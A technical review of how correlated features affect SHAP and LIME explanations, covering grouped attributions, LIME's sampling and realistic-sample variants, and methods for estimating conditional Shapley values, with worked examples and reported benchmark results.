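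Agreement is automatic here, because a single player always receives the whole difference from the average. For a better test, suppose a third feature $x_3$ also has mean 0 and equals 2 at the instance, and the model is $f_C(x)+x_3$, where $f_C$ is the model whose extra term vanishes when $x_1=x_2$. If $x_3$ is independent of the pair, marginal and conditional SHAP both give 2 to the pair and 2 to $x_3$. Marginal SHAP still combines the pair from one row with $x_3$ from another, but these hybrids are realistic because independent features can occur in any such combination.

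Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that if the groups are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional value functions coincide for any model when groups are the players. To get the same agreement by adding up per-feature scores within each group, the model must also be additive across groups.

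If the group is correlated with features outside it, the same dispute arises over how to divide credit between the group and those features. If $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with the pair and the model is $f_A(x)=x_1$, marginal SHAP gives 2 to the pair and 0 to $x_3$, while conditional SHAP gives 1.1 and 0.9. Inputs that combine high values for the pair with a low $x_3$ are again unrealistic.

Aas and colleagues found large disagreements between their conditional method and KernelSHAP over groups of real features. They explained a model of mortgage default by sorting its 28 features into 12 groups and adding up the attributions in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The true values are unknown, so we can't tell which method was right, but the example shows that the choice of value function can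 matter just as much after the attributions of correlated features are added up.

Owen values keep correlated features together only when computing group totals. To divide a group's total among its members, the method adds them one at a time. With the marginal value function, this means evaluating the model with part of the group known and the rest taken from another row. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the only group, the permitted orderings are the same two as before, and the attributions for $f_C$ are again 5 and −3. With ten features in two groups of five, Owen values use 124 of the 1,024 coalitions. None of these splits both groups, but 120 split one group and so still break correlations. Using the conditional value function within the group would avoid this but would credit unused features.

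### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by statistical dependence. They say there is no gold standard and recommend trying several groupings. In their example, a model of car insurance claims, they group 23 features into personal information, driving record and car details. These groups are easy to understand. For a father of two whose licence had been revoked and who had ten penalty points, the driving record raised the predicted risk most. But groups chosen by meaning can still depend on each other. For example, income is in the personal information group and the car's value is in the car details group, but richer people tend to own more expensive cars.

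Grouping features by dependence comes closer to meeting the condition that makes the method work. Aas and colleagues measure how consistently two features rise and fall together, then merge the most similar features into clusters. Miroshnikov and colleagues use a measure based on mutual information, which also detects relationships that don't consistently rise or fall. Both approaches require someone to decide when to stop merging. Stopping early leaves correlated features in different groups, while stopping late can put nearly all the features into one group, whose score is then close to the whole difference being explained.

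*Shapley Sets* (2023) instead groups features whose contributions to the value function cannot be separated. With the marginal value function, this would keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ apart in $3x_1+x_2$ however strongly they were correlated, but group them in $f_C$, where they interact. This is a sensible way to describe how the program combines its inputs, but the groups may still be dependent in the data.

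Grouping also hides information that an auditor may need. The personal information group in the insurance example contains gender along with income, education, distance to work and nine other features, so an auditor cannot tell from the group's score whether the model uses gender. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can disguise the contributions of single features, but they think the benefits outweigh this risk when there are many features.

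Grouping can hide which feature a model uses. Suppose $x_1$ is a protected attribute and $x_2$ is a permitted feature that always matches it. The group gets a score of 2 in both $f_A$ and $f_B$, which correctly reflects that the two models make the same prediction for every real person. But $f_A$ uses the protected attribute and $f_B$ does not, and an organisation that has promised not to use the attribute needs to know which model it has. Owen values do not settle this, because how they divide the score within the group again depends on the value function.

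### Testing specified changes to the inputs

An auditor can test whether a model uses $x_1$ by changing that field alone. At (2, 2), setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output of $f_A$ from 2 to 0 and leaves $f_B$ at 2. The altered input is unrealistic, but the auditor is testing the program and can see exactly which input produced the answer. To learn what the models would output for a different real person, the auditor has to change both features. Setting both to 1 lowers the output of all three models from 2 to 1.

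Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing. Once the user has defined the task, they can complete it by running the model repeatedly, with a known error rate. Their example is checking whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

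Their guarantee does not require the altered inputs to be realistic, so the user has to add that condition when features are correlated. In the running example, lowering $x_2$ alone from 2 to 1.5 is a realistic test, but lowering it to 0 is not.

For larger changes, the result again depends on whether changing one feature causes the other to change. In the model $3x_1+x_2$, lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 reduces the output from 8 to 5 if $x_2$ stays at 2. If $x_2$ responds to $x_1$ and falls to 1.1, the output drops to 4.1. The test can't show which case is correct, but it requires the user to state the assumption, which an attribution usually leaves implicit.

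In the 2026 blog post *Explainability in machine learning*, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino favour moving away from per-feature scores after a simulation in which correlated features led to unreliable rankings. They suggest reporting scores for groups of features, but warn that defining the groups can become a research task of its own when many variables are correlated. They also propose examining how outputs respond to structured "what if" changes, but do not specify how to choose those changes.

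The main limitation is that a test covers only the changes someone thought to try. Its results also do not add up to the prediction. Testing suits an auditor with a definite question better than an analyst who does not yet know where to look. Some users also need a list of reasons. Miroshnikov and colleagues note that US lenders must explain which attributes contributed to the decision when they reject an application. For them, a score for each group of related features may be a workable compromise, provided they check any protected attribute separately.

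## How LIME samples around an instance, and attempts to make its samples realistic

Unlike a SHAP attribution, a LIME coefficient estimates how the output changes as a feature varies near the instance. As with SHAP, the samples can either break the correlations between features or keep them. Keeping them creates an additional problem for LIME, because a linear surrogate cannot separate the effects of two features that always move together.

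### The default procedure for tabular data

LIME's documentation lists the default settings, and *lime tabular*, a slightly older copy of the source code, shows how the software uses them:

1. **Binning.** LIME cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The surrogate sees only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the instance.
2. **Sampling.** LIME generates 5,000 samples, one of which is the instance itself. For each feature separately, it picks a bin at random, in proportion to the bin's share of the training rows, and then draws a value inside that bin.
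3. **Weighting.** A sample at distance $d$ from the instance gets the weight $\exp(-d^2/2w^2)$, where $w$ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With binning on, $d^2$ is the number of features that have left the instance's bin.
4. **Fitting.** LIME runs the model on the samples and fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the squared coefficients. It reports at most ten features.

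If the user turns binning off, LIME draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution with that feature's standard deviation, centred by default on its training mean. The user can centre the distribution on the instance instead, but this option has no effect while binning is on. With binning off, LIME uses the Euclidean distance between standardised features.

All these versions draw the features independently. Ribeiro (2016), who wrote the software, put "some form of conditional sampling" on its to-do list, but the documentation still lists no such option. The only alternative it lists, Latin hypercube sampling, spreads the draws more evenly but does not use the correlations between features.

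### What independent sampling does to the slopes

Take the earlier case in which $x_1=x_2$ in every real row and the model is $f_C(x)=x_1+2x_1(x_1-x_2)$. Suppose binning is off and the samples are centred on the instance (2, 2). If a sample moves $x_1$ by $u$ and $x_2$ by $v$, the output is

$$f_C(2+u,\,2+v)=2+5u-4v+2u^2-2uv$$

The draws are independent and symmetric around the instance, so the last two terms do not affect the fitted slopes, which are 5 and −4.

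In real rows $u$ always equals $v$, and the output rises by 1 when both features rise by 1. The surrogate's slopes add up to 1, so it predicts this joint change correctly. But the slope of −4 implies that raising $x_2$ lowers the prediction, which happens only for inputs that never occur.

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) warns that the centre and range of the samples affect the explanation. In this example, centring the samples on the training mean changes the slopes to 2.9 and −1.9. Most samples then lie near (0, 0), and weighting moves their effective centre only to (0.94, 0.94), less than halfway to the instance.

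With binning on, each coefficient compares the instance's quartile with the other three instead of measuring a slope. An $x_1$ of 2 falls in the top quartile, above 0.67. If the values in each bin follow the feature's own distribution, the coefficients are about 3.45 for $x_1$ and −0.53 for $x_2$. Together they imply that the output is 2.92 higher when both features are in the top quartile than when neither is. In real rows the difference is only 1.69, so the default setting overstates even the joint change.

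With binning off, the distance weights can be larger for unrealistic samples than for realistic ones. The impossible input (2, 0) gets almost six times as much weight as the real point (0, 0) because it is closer to the instance.

### Realistic samples make the features collinear

If LIME samples only real points, the two columns in the regression are identical, and any pair of slopes that adds up to 1 fits the outputs perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Adding a light ridge penalty gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about (0.5, 0.5).

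| Samples for $f_C$ at (2, 2), binning off | Slope of $x_1$ | Slope of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, centred on the instance | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Independent, centred on the training mean | 2.9 | −1.9 | 1 |
| Real points only, light ridge penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Realistic sampling has removed the influence of impossible inputs, but the equal split comes from the penalty, not the model. The models $f_A(x)=x_1$ and $f_B(x)=x_2$ would get the same slopes, so, as with conditional SHAP, a feature that the model doesn't use gets half the credit.

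Statisticians call this problem collinearity, and it can occur even when the features are not exactly equal. Suppose the correlation is 0.99, and LIME draws realistic samples, uses its default weights and fits with a ridge penalty of 1. The slopes for $f_C$ are about 3.2 and −2.2 with 5,000 samples, but about 0.9 and 0.0 with 100. The model and the instance are the same in both cases, but the penalty has more influence when there are fewer samples. Anyone who restricts LIME to real rows is likely to have few samples, as in the second case.

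Ridge regression also tends to split a shared effect among correlated features. LIME reports only ten features by default, so it can leave out every feature in a correlated group even when the group as a whole matters more than any feature listed.

### Words, image regions and a test for shift

For text, LIME deletes words or replaces them with a placeholder. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and fills some of them with a flat colour. Neighbouring words and pixels depend heavily on one another, so the altered samples rarely resemble anything in the training data.

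Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested how much such samples differ from real data. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and used LIME to explain its predictions for 717 test posts. For each post, they used a statistical test to compare LIME's samples with the most similar training posts. They then compared the classifier's outputs on the two sets.

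| Sample size | Posts where the inputs differed | Posts where the outputs differed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 417 | 239 |
| 5 | 681 | 209 |
| 20 | 717 | 515 |
| 100 | 717 | 716 |
| 200 | 717 | 717 |

For 188 photographs from ImageNet, both the inputs and the outputs differed every time, at every sample size from 50 to 500.

These rates exaggerate the problem in two ways. A larger sample lets the test detect smaller differences, so a rejection rate of 100% does not mean the difference is large. LIME's samples also contain only words from the post being explained, so they would differ from neighbouring posts even if every sample were a natural sentence. The image comparison is even less closely matched, because it used random training images from the predicted class instead of similar ones.

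Rahnama and Boström also measured fidelity, how closely the surrogate's output matches the model's. They judged it not much better than random for text and worse for images. But fidelity fell as the shift grew in only some cases, so unrealistic samples may not be the main cause of the low fidelity. A linear surrogate can also fit badly for other reasons, such as strong interactions between words.

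### Sampling from nearby rows or an estimated density

Rahnama and Boström suggest replacing LIME's samples with training rows near the instance. This guarantees realistic inputs, but there may be few such rows. With two features and a correlation of 0.9, only about 3% of real rows lie within 0.5 of (2, 2), and the share shrinks quickly as features are added. A variant called DLIME clusters the training data and samples from the instance's nearest neighbours. *Select Wisely and Explain* (2021) reports that DLIME's clusters are uneven in size, which lowers the fidelity of its explanations.

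Other variants learn the data's distribution and draw new samples from it. Knab and colleagues list several in their survey. GMM-LIME fits a mixture of normal distributions, and ALIME uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct the data. MeLIME lets the user choose among four generators. A learned generator can supply as many samples as the regression needs, but the explanation then depends on a second model that may be wrong. *Select Wisely and Explain* calls the extra work this creates for ALIME "explaining the explainer".

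In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a simple dataset with two features and two crescent-shaped classes. They drew uniform samples within 0.2 of each of 50 points, then transformed the samples to resemble the real data, using between 2 and 100 quantiles to estimate its distribution. With more quantiles, the samples became more realistic, and the surrogate moved closer to one trained on samples from the true distribution.

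Kleinlein and colleagues concede that this result may seem somewhat trivial. The comparison uses the surrogate from realistic samples as the correct one, so it could not have favoured independent sampling. The transformation may also miss the correlations, because standard quantile transformations correct the range and shape of each feature's values separately, but not how the features vary together.

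For photographs, whose true distribution is unavailable, they changed LIME to apply noise, blur or a change in contrast to the chosen regions instead of covering them with flat patches. They also replaced LIME's distance, which counts altered regions, with a measure designed to match how similar two pictures look to people. They tested these changes on an existing dataset of 25 images, which includes copies of each image with noise, blur or altered contrast at four intensities. They reasoned that a good method should explain an image and its distorted copy in much the same way.

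The two explanations were always closer on average with the perceptual distance than with the original distance. Matching the type of perturbation to the type of distortion also helped, or at least did no harm, but only with the original distance. However, a method that gave every image the same explanation would get a perfect score on this test. Mild blurring may also change the model's output less than a flat patch does, which would produce smaller coefficients, and two sets of small coefficients are close together even if they are wrong.

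### Reducing the influence of unrealistic samples

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, keep LIME's samples but score how realistic each one is. Their method, LIME+, trains a separate network to measure how closely an image resembles the typical members of its most similar class. It rescales this score so that the original image scores 1 and a fully grey image scores 0. They prefer this to discarding samples below a threshold, which they consider hard for users to set.

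LIME+ then multiplies the model's output by the score. Multiplying the sample's weight in the regression would be more natural, and would only reduce that sample's influence on the surrogate. Suppose a classifier returns 0.8 for every input, and an image has two regions. The score is 1 with both regions visible, 0.5 with one greyed out and 0 with both greyed out, so the adjusted outputs are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The surrogate gives each region a coefficient of 0.4, although neither region affects the classifier's output. Scaling the weights instead would leave both coefficients at zero, apart from any effect of the ridge penalty.

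Joint Baseline Shapley, which multiplies the output by the data's density, has the same flaw. Both methods credit a feature for making the input look realistic.

Qiu and colleagues tested LIME+ by showing 39 people explanations from LIME and LIME+ for ten images and asking which was better. They did not use numerical measures of accuracy, which they considered unsuitable for LIME's output. People preferred LIME+ on all five criteria, including trust and understanding. The preference was moderate, at 0.45 to 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 2.37 when the researchers added the same correction to another method, RISE.

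The ten images came from those where the two methods visibly differed, so the preference may not hold for a typical image. People can also prefer an explanation because it highlights the object they recognise, even if the classifier didn't rely on it. The scoring network took 68 minutes to train on a dataset of about 4,500 images and 144 hours on ImageNet, using four graphics processors.

### Rewriting text with a language model

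LIME-LLM uses a large language model to fill the gaps that LIME would leave in a sentence. For each sample, it keeps some of the words and has the language model replace the others. Half the replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label, and the other half to push the prediction towards a different label. Mihaila and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write all 20 samples for a sentence in a single call. The surrogate represents each sample only by which of the original words it kept.

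They designed this procedure as an alternative to LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the whole sentence. A free paraphrase can change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so the regression cannot separate the effects of these changes on the output. Mihaila and colleagues describe this as collinearity, the same problem that realistic samples cause for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

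The comparison used 150 short texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. The texts came from film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. The score is the probability that a method ranks a word that people marked as important above one they did not mark, so random ranking scores 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
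|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets, ahead even of integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked words, integrated gradients did better than LIME-LLM on the first two datasets.

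The gains over LIME, which Mihaila and colleagues put at 34% to 135%, are hard to interpret. LIME's score of 0.255 is far worse than chance, and reversing its ranking would raise the score to 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. Noisy samples would pull a score towards 0.5, so the cause must be more systematic, possibly how the evaluation treats positive and negative coefficients. LLiMe's score for hateful posts is also unreliable, since it failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of them, probably because of safety filters.

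The test measures agreement with people, who may mark different words from those the classifier uses. LIME-LLM has an advantage here because it deliberately masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Its ranking could therefore match human judgement partly because of the language model's own understanding of the text. The reference labels may add to this advantage. The main text says two human annotators labelled the reviews and ungrammatical sentences, but an appendix says a language model generated those labels and people then checked them.

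The rewrites may also change more than the intended word. Mihaila and colleagues instruct the language model to keep the unmasked words unchanged, but they do not report checking how often it did. They also acknowledge that the method changes whole phrases to keep the text fluent, which spreads importance across the phrase. If a group of words always changes together, the surrogate cannot separate their effects, as in the example with two equal features.

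Even when the language model follows its rewriting instructions perfectly, the result depends on which replacement it chooses. Suppose a classifier gives "The movie was bad" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the language model replaces "bad" with "dull", the probability might fall only to 0.93, and "bad" would seem to matter very little. Replacing it with "great" might lower the probability to 0.03, which would make "bad" seem to decide the prediction. The surrogate treats both samples the same way, as sentences without "bad".

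Replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 as the language model also lowered the score for film reviews from 0.681 to 0.578, although the classifier had not changed. The linear regression has only 20 samples, so a sentence of 20 words or more has more coefficients to estimate than samples, and the fit again depends on the penalty.

LIME-LLM took about 58 minutes to explain the 150 texts, or 23 seconds each, compared with 11 hours for LLiMe. Direct comparisons with the other fixes are scarce. Knab and colleagues found no available code for half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many of the papers compared their method only with the original LIME.

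## Whether conditional distributions can be estimated well enough

Conditional SHAP needs the model's expected output for every coalition. The values for the empty and full coalitions are easy to get, which leaves $2^M-2$ to estimate for a model with $M$ features. That is two in the running example, 1,022 with ten features and 16,382 with fourteen. KernelSHAP reduces the number by sampling coalitions, but each sampled coalition still needs its own estimate.

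*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Lars Olsen and Dennis Christensen) sorts the estimators into two families. Sampling methods draw values for the absent features from an estimate of their distribution given the known ones, run the model on the completed inputs and average the outputs. Regression methods predict the model's output directly from the known features, without estimating that distribution.

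### Sampling the absent features

The simplest sampling method assumes that the features are jointly normal, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The absent features are then also normal once the others are known, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S^*-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

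These formulas gave the mean of 1.8 for $x_2$ in the running example. The analyst estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the training data, and small errors in them change the attributions only slightly. For the model $3x_1+x_2$ at (2, 2), the conditional attributions are $6-2\rho$ and $2+2\rho$. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, they are 4.2 and 3.8, and an analyst who estimates it as 0.8 gets 4.4 and 3.6. Marginal SHAP, which in effect sets the correlation to zero, gives 6 and 2.

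Many real features are far from normally distributed, so Aas and colleagues also proposed a Gaussian copula, which models each feature's distribution separately from the dependence between features. It converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, samples on that scale with the formulas above, and converts the results back. This handles skewed features but still assumes a normal kind of dependence, in which extreme values of two features rarely occur together.

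*Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) relaxes that assumption. A vine copula builds the joint distribution from a separate two-feature copula for each pair, or 45 for ten features, and each pair can have its own form of dependence. But a vine puts the features in an order that limits which coalitions it can handle quickly. With the order 1-2-3-4, drawing features 3 and 4 given 1 and 2 is easy, but drawing 2 and 3 given 1 and 4 requires slow numerical integration. Covering every coalition of $M$ features takes about $2^{M-2}$ vines, or 256 for ten features.

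A variant halves that number by keeping KernelSHAP's hybrid inputs and weighting each one by how well the values filled in for absent features fit the known values. In the running example, the correct weight for (2, 1.8) is about 25,000 times the weight for (2, 0).

Weighted neighbours make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each training row $x^i$, Aas and colleagues measure the distance to the instance on the known features only, and turn it into a weight:

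$$D_S(x^*,x^i)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S^*-x_S^i)^\top\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S^*-x_S^i)}{|S|}},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{D_S^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The method then combines the instance's known values with each row's values for the absent features and takes the weighted average of the outputs. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how close a row must be to count. If it is very large, all rows get equal weight and the method becomes KernelSHAP. With unlimited data, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives attributions of 4.22 and 3.78 in the running example, 0.5 gives 4.56 and 3.44, and 1 gives 5.1 and 2.9.

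A narrow bandwidth is more accurate, but it leaves few rows to average. Suppose there are 2,000 training rows with independent normal features, and the instance lies one standard deviation from the mean on each known feature. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the weighted average is equivalent to averaging about 170 rows when one feature is known and about 7 when three are. With five known features, the nearest row often dominates the average.

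More flexible methods learn the conditional distribution. Conditional inference trees split the training rows on the known features and draw the absent values from rows in the same leaf as the instance. Variational autoencoders compress each row into a few hidden variables and reconstruct it from them. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder that receives only the known features, with the absent ones replaced by −1, and train it to produce the same hidden variables as the full encoder. To fill in the absent features, they pass the known ones through this encoder, draw values for the hidden variables, and decode them into a complete row.

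### Predicting the model's output directly

Because the conditional expectation minimises squared error, a regression can learn it from the training rows, using the model's own outputs as the targets:

$$v(S)=E[f(x)\mid x_S=x_S^*]=\arg\min_c E\bigl[(f(x)-c)^2\mid x_S=x_S^*\bigr]$$

Regression has the advantage of running the model only on real rows, whereas a sampling method that estimates the distribution badly still creates unrealistic inputs. Suppose $f_C(x)=x_1+2x_1(x_1-x_2)$, the two features are equal in every real row, and the conditional attributions at (2, 2) are (1, 1). Weighted neighbours with a bandwidth of 0.5 give (2.4, −0.4), because a neighbour's $x_2$ differs slightly from 2 and the model's output is very sensitive to differences between the two features. Regression gives (1, 1) because it uses only the model's outputs on real rows, where the features are equal.

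The analyst can fit a separate regression for each coalition or a single one for all of them. A single regression needs training rows with some features blanked out, plus markers showing which are missing. With three features, each row becomes six, one for each coalition that is neither empty nor full. Frye and colleagues' second estimator is a single regression, a neural network that receives the known features, with −1 in place of the rest, and learns to predict the model's output for coalitions drawn with Shapley's weights.

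They compared their two estimators with marginal sampling on four datasets. The true conditional values were mostly unknown, so they scored each method by the average squared gap between the model's output for a row and the estimated value of a coalition of that row's features:

| Dataset | Marginal sampling | Autoencoder | Single regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
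| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

Even a perfect estimator would score above zero, because a few features cannot fully determine the output. In the running example, the exact conditional values score 0.95 and the marginal ones score 5. The minimum score is the same for every method, so the scores rank methods correctly but don't show how much error remains. The drug data are an exception, because the values from matching real people are available and score 0.0436. Relative to that score, the regression removed about 97% of marginal sampling's excess error, and the autoencoder removed about half.

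The regression also varied less when retrained, and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model. But it has to be trained again for each model, while one autoencoder can serve every model that uses the same data.

### The 2019 simulations

Aas and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data, for which they could compute the true conditional attributions. They ran each experiment ten times, each time with 2,000 new training rows and 100 new test points. The data had three or ten features, which were normally distributed, skewed with heavy tails or, in the three-feature experiments only, clustered around two centres. The models were linear regressions and ensembles of trees.

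With three normal features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. At a correlation of 0.05, the conditional attributions in the running example would be 5.9 and 2.1, while the marginal ones would be 6 and 2. The result shows that the new estimators were accurate enough for a difference of roughly this size to matter, but it doesn't show that such a weak correlation makes marginal SHAP misleading.

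The best method depended on the data. Assuming normality worked best when the features were normal, and weighted neighbours worked best when they formed two clusters. With ten features, weighted neighbours did well for coalitions with few known features but lost to the normal and copula methods for larger ones. So Aas and colleagues combined them, using neighbours for up to three known features and a normal or copula model beyond that. They chose the cut-off of three by informal trial. The combination had the lowest errors on ten skewed features:

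| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Weighted neighbours | 0.307 |
| Neighbours, then copula | 0.236 |
| Neighbours, then normal | 0.199 |

Assuming a normal distribution cut the error by two-thirds compared with not modelling the conditional distribution at all, even on data that were far from normal. TreeSHAP was hardly better than KernelSHAP, and with ten normally distributed features it was worse than KernelSHAP when the correlation was high.

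These studies all treat the conditional value as the truth, so they measure only estimation error. They cannot show that conditional SHAP is the right target, and its critics deny that it is. KernelSHAP's error of 1.182 is mostly the difference between the marginal and conditional definitions, which more data would not remove. The other rows are more informative because they show how close each method gets to the target it was designed for.

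Aas and colleagues released their methods in the R package shapr. It now includes a broad range of conditional estimators and can also be used from Python.

### A pretrained model for tables

Fitting one regression per coalition tends to be the more accurate regression approach, but training a thousand neural networks to explain one model is slow. Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes training rows and new rows together and predicts the outcomes for the new rows in one pass, so it doesn't need retraining for each coalition.

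Olsen and Christensen simulated eight normally distributed features, with 1,000 training rows and 250 points to explain. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the model included nonlinear effects and interactions. Methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution did best, as expected with normal data. They did notably worse when the data came from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, and it beat the autoencoder and the conditional trees at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. By default it averages eight passes over slightly altered inputs, but a single pass was about as accurate and cut the total time from 210 seconds to 64.

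Using TabPFN as a single regression for all coalitions worked less well. It did poorly when absent features were passed to it as missing values, probably because its training tables seldom had whole columns missing. Adding rows with blanked-out features to its input helped, but the study limited this input to 50,000 rows, which allows about 200 rows per coalition with eight features and only three with fourteen.

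They also tested five real datasets, using the same kind of score as Frye and colleagues. The table gives TabPFN's best score with one regression per coalition:

| Dataset | Features | Marginal sampling | Autoencoder | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical features | 7 | 8.679 | 1.182 (2.6 hours) | 1.135 (2 minutes) |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 (12 hours) | 1.142 (4 minutes) |
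| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.128 (22 minutes) | 0.125 (12 minutes) |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.093 (6 hours) | 0.129 (29 minutes) |
| Adult | 14 | 0.041 | 0.027 (5.5 days) | 0.029 (11 hours) |

The times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary ones.

TabPFN had the best score on the first three datasets, though sometimes by very little. On the diabetes data, ordinary linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds. They did well because the model being explained was also linear.

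The wine data show the reverse. The model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and TabPFN is better at learning smooth functions. The TabPFN versions scored between 0.129 and 0.145, and the worst did no better than marginal sampling. Random forest regressions scored 0.071. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than the tree-based methods on this dataset, but the gap is large. A perfect estimator would score about 0.071 or less, so at least 0.058 of TabPFN's best score is estimation error, compared with at least 0.074 for marginal sampling. This gives some support to Taufiq and colleagues' objection that conditional SHAP can require a second model that is hard to train.

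Olsen and Christensen advise using a regression similar to the model being explained. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of model it is can try several estimators and compare their scores on rows held back from training, since the score doesn't require the true values.

### Many features, few rows and mixed data

The tests against known attributions used ten features or fewer, because computing the true value for every coalition quickly becomes impractical as features are added. On Frye and colleagues' digit images, a single neural network handled hundreds of pixels and still did much better than marginal sampling. But nobody knows the lowest possible score for those images, so the remaining error could be small or large.

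Fitting a distribution becomes computationally demanding at a lower number of features. Gnasso considers vine copulas practical for dozens of features but slow beyond about 100, even when he samples the orderings instead of using every coalition. Treating the weaker links in a vine as independent reduces the computation. Beyond a few hundred features, he recommends scoring groups of features.

Small samples degrade the flexible methods most. Weighted neighbours have few nearby rows to use, while a normal distribution needs only means and covariances, so it remains usable, though its estimates are biased if the data have another shape. Olsen and Christensen repeated their simulation with 100 and with 5,000 training rows and report similar conclusions, but don't give the figures. On the diabetes dataset, which has only 332 training rows, the normal, copula, autoencoder, linear and TabPFN methods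 all scored between 0.125 and 0.128, so a simple method may do almost as well as a flexible one when data are scarce.

A large dataset can also have few rows near an unusual instance. If $x_1$ is 4 in the running example, 2,000 training rows will probably contain no value that high. Weighted-neighbour estimates then use rows that are not very near, and a regression has to extrapolate. A normal model still returns a mean of 3.6 for $x_2$, which is correct here only because the data are normal. For rare instances, conditional SHAP therefore also depends on how the estimator extrapolates. This has little effect on average scores, since most test rows are ordinary.

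Some methods don't work in their basic form when the data include categorical features. Occupation and marital status, for example, don't follow a normal distribution and have no natural ranking for a copula to use. For the neighbour method, Aas and colleagues suggest converting each category into a column of zeros and ones, but a feature with hundreds of categories then becomes hundreds of columns. For the normal and copula methods, they suggest training a network to represent categories as numbers, which adds another model that could be wrong.

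Trees, autoencoders and many regressions can handle categories more directly. Olsen and Christensen give no scores for the normal, copula and neighbour methods on their two mixed datasets, abalone with all features and Adult. Every autoencoder and TabPFN score in the table for those datasets is well below marginal sampling's, so mixed data limit the choice of estimator more than they prevent estimation. Estimation can still be slow. TabPFN took 11 hours to explain predictions for 162 people in the Adult data, and the slowest alternative took 35 days.

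### Confidence intervals

Users cannot tell from a low average error how far a particular score might be from the truth. Gnasso notes that shapr reports no confidence intervals with established coverage. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be 0.95.

In September 2026, he proposed intervals for a global measure of importance, not for the attributions of a single prediction. The measure credits each feature with how much it reduces the mean squared difference between the model's output and a coalition's conditional value, averaged over coalitions with Shapley's weights. He fits a Gaussian copula to two-thirds of the rows, evaluates the importance on the remaining third, and rotates so that each row is used for evaluation once.

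His simulations used 500 rows and the model $2x_1+x_2+x_3$, with two further features that the model ignored. When all five were independent, coverage was between 0.91 and 0.96. With a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, it fell to 0.73 for $x_1$ and 0.68 for $x_2$. More data made it worse:

| Rows | Coverage for $x_1$ | Standard error reported | Actual spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
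| 500 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The estimates are right on average, but their spread stops shrinking while the reported error keeps falling. Gnasso attributes this to the correlation. When one feature nearly determines another, the conditional distribution is almost degenerate, and the conditions his theorem requires do not hold at these sample sizes.

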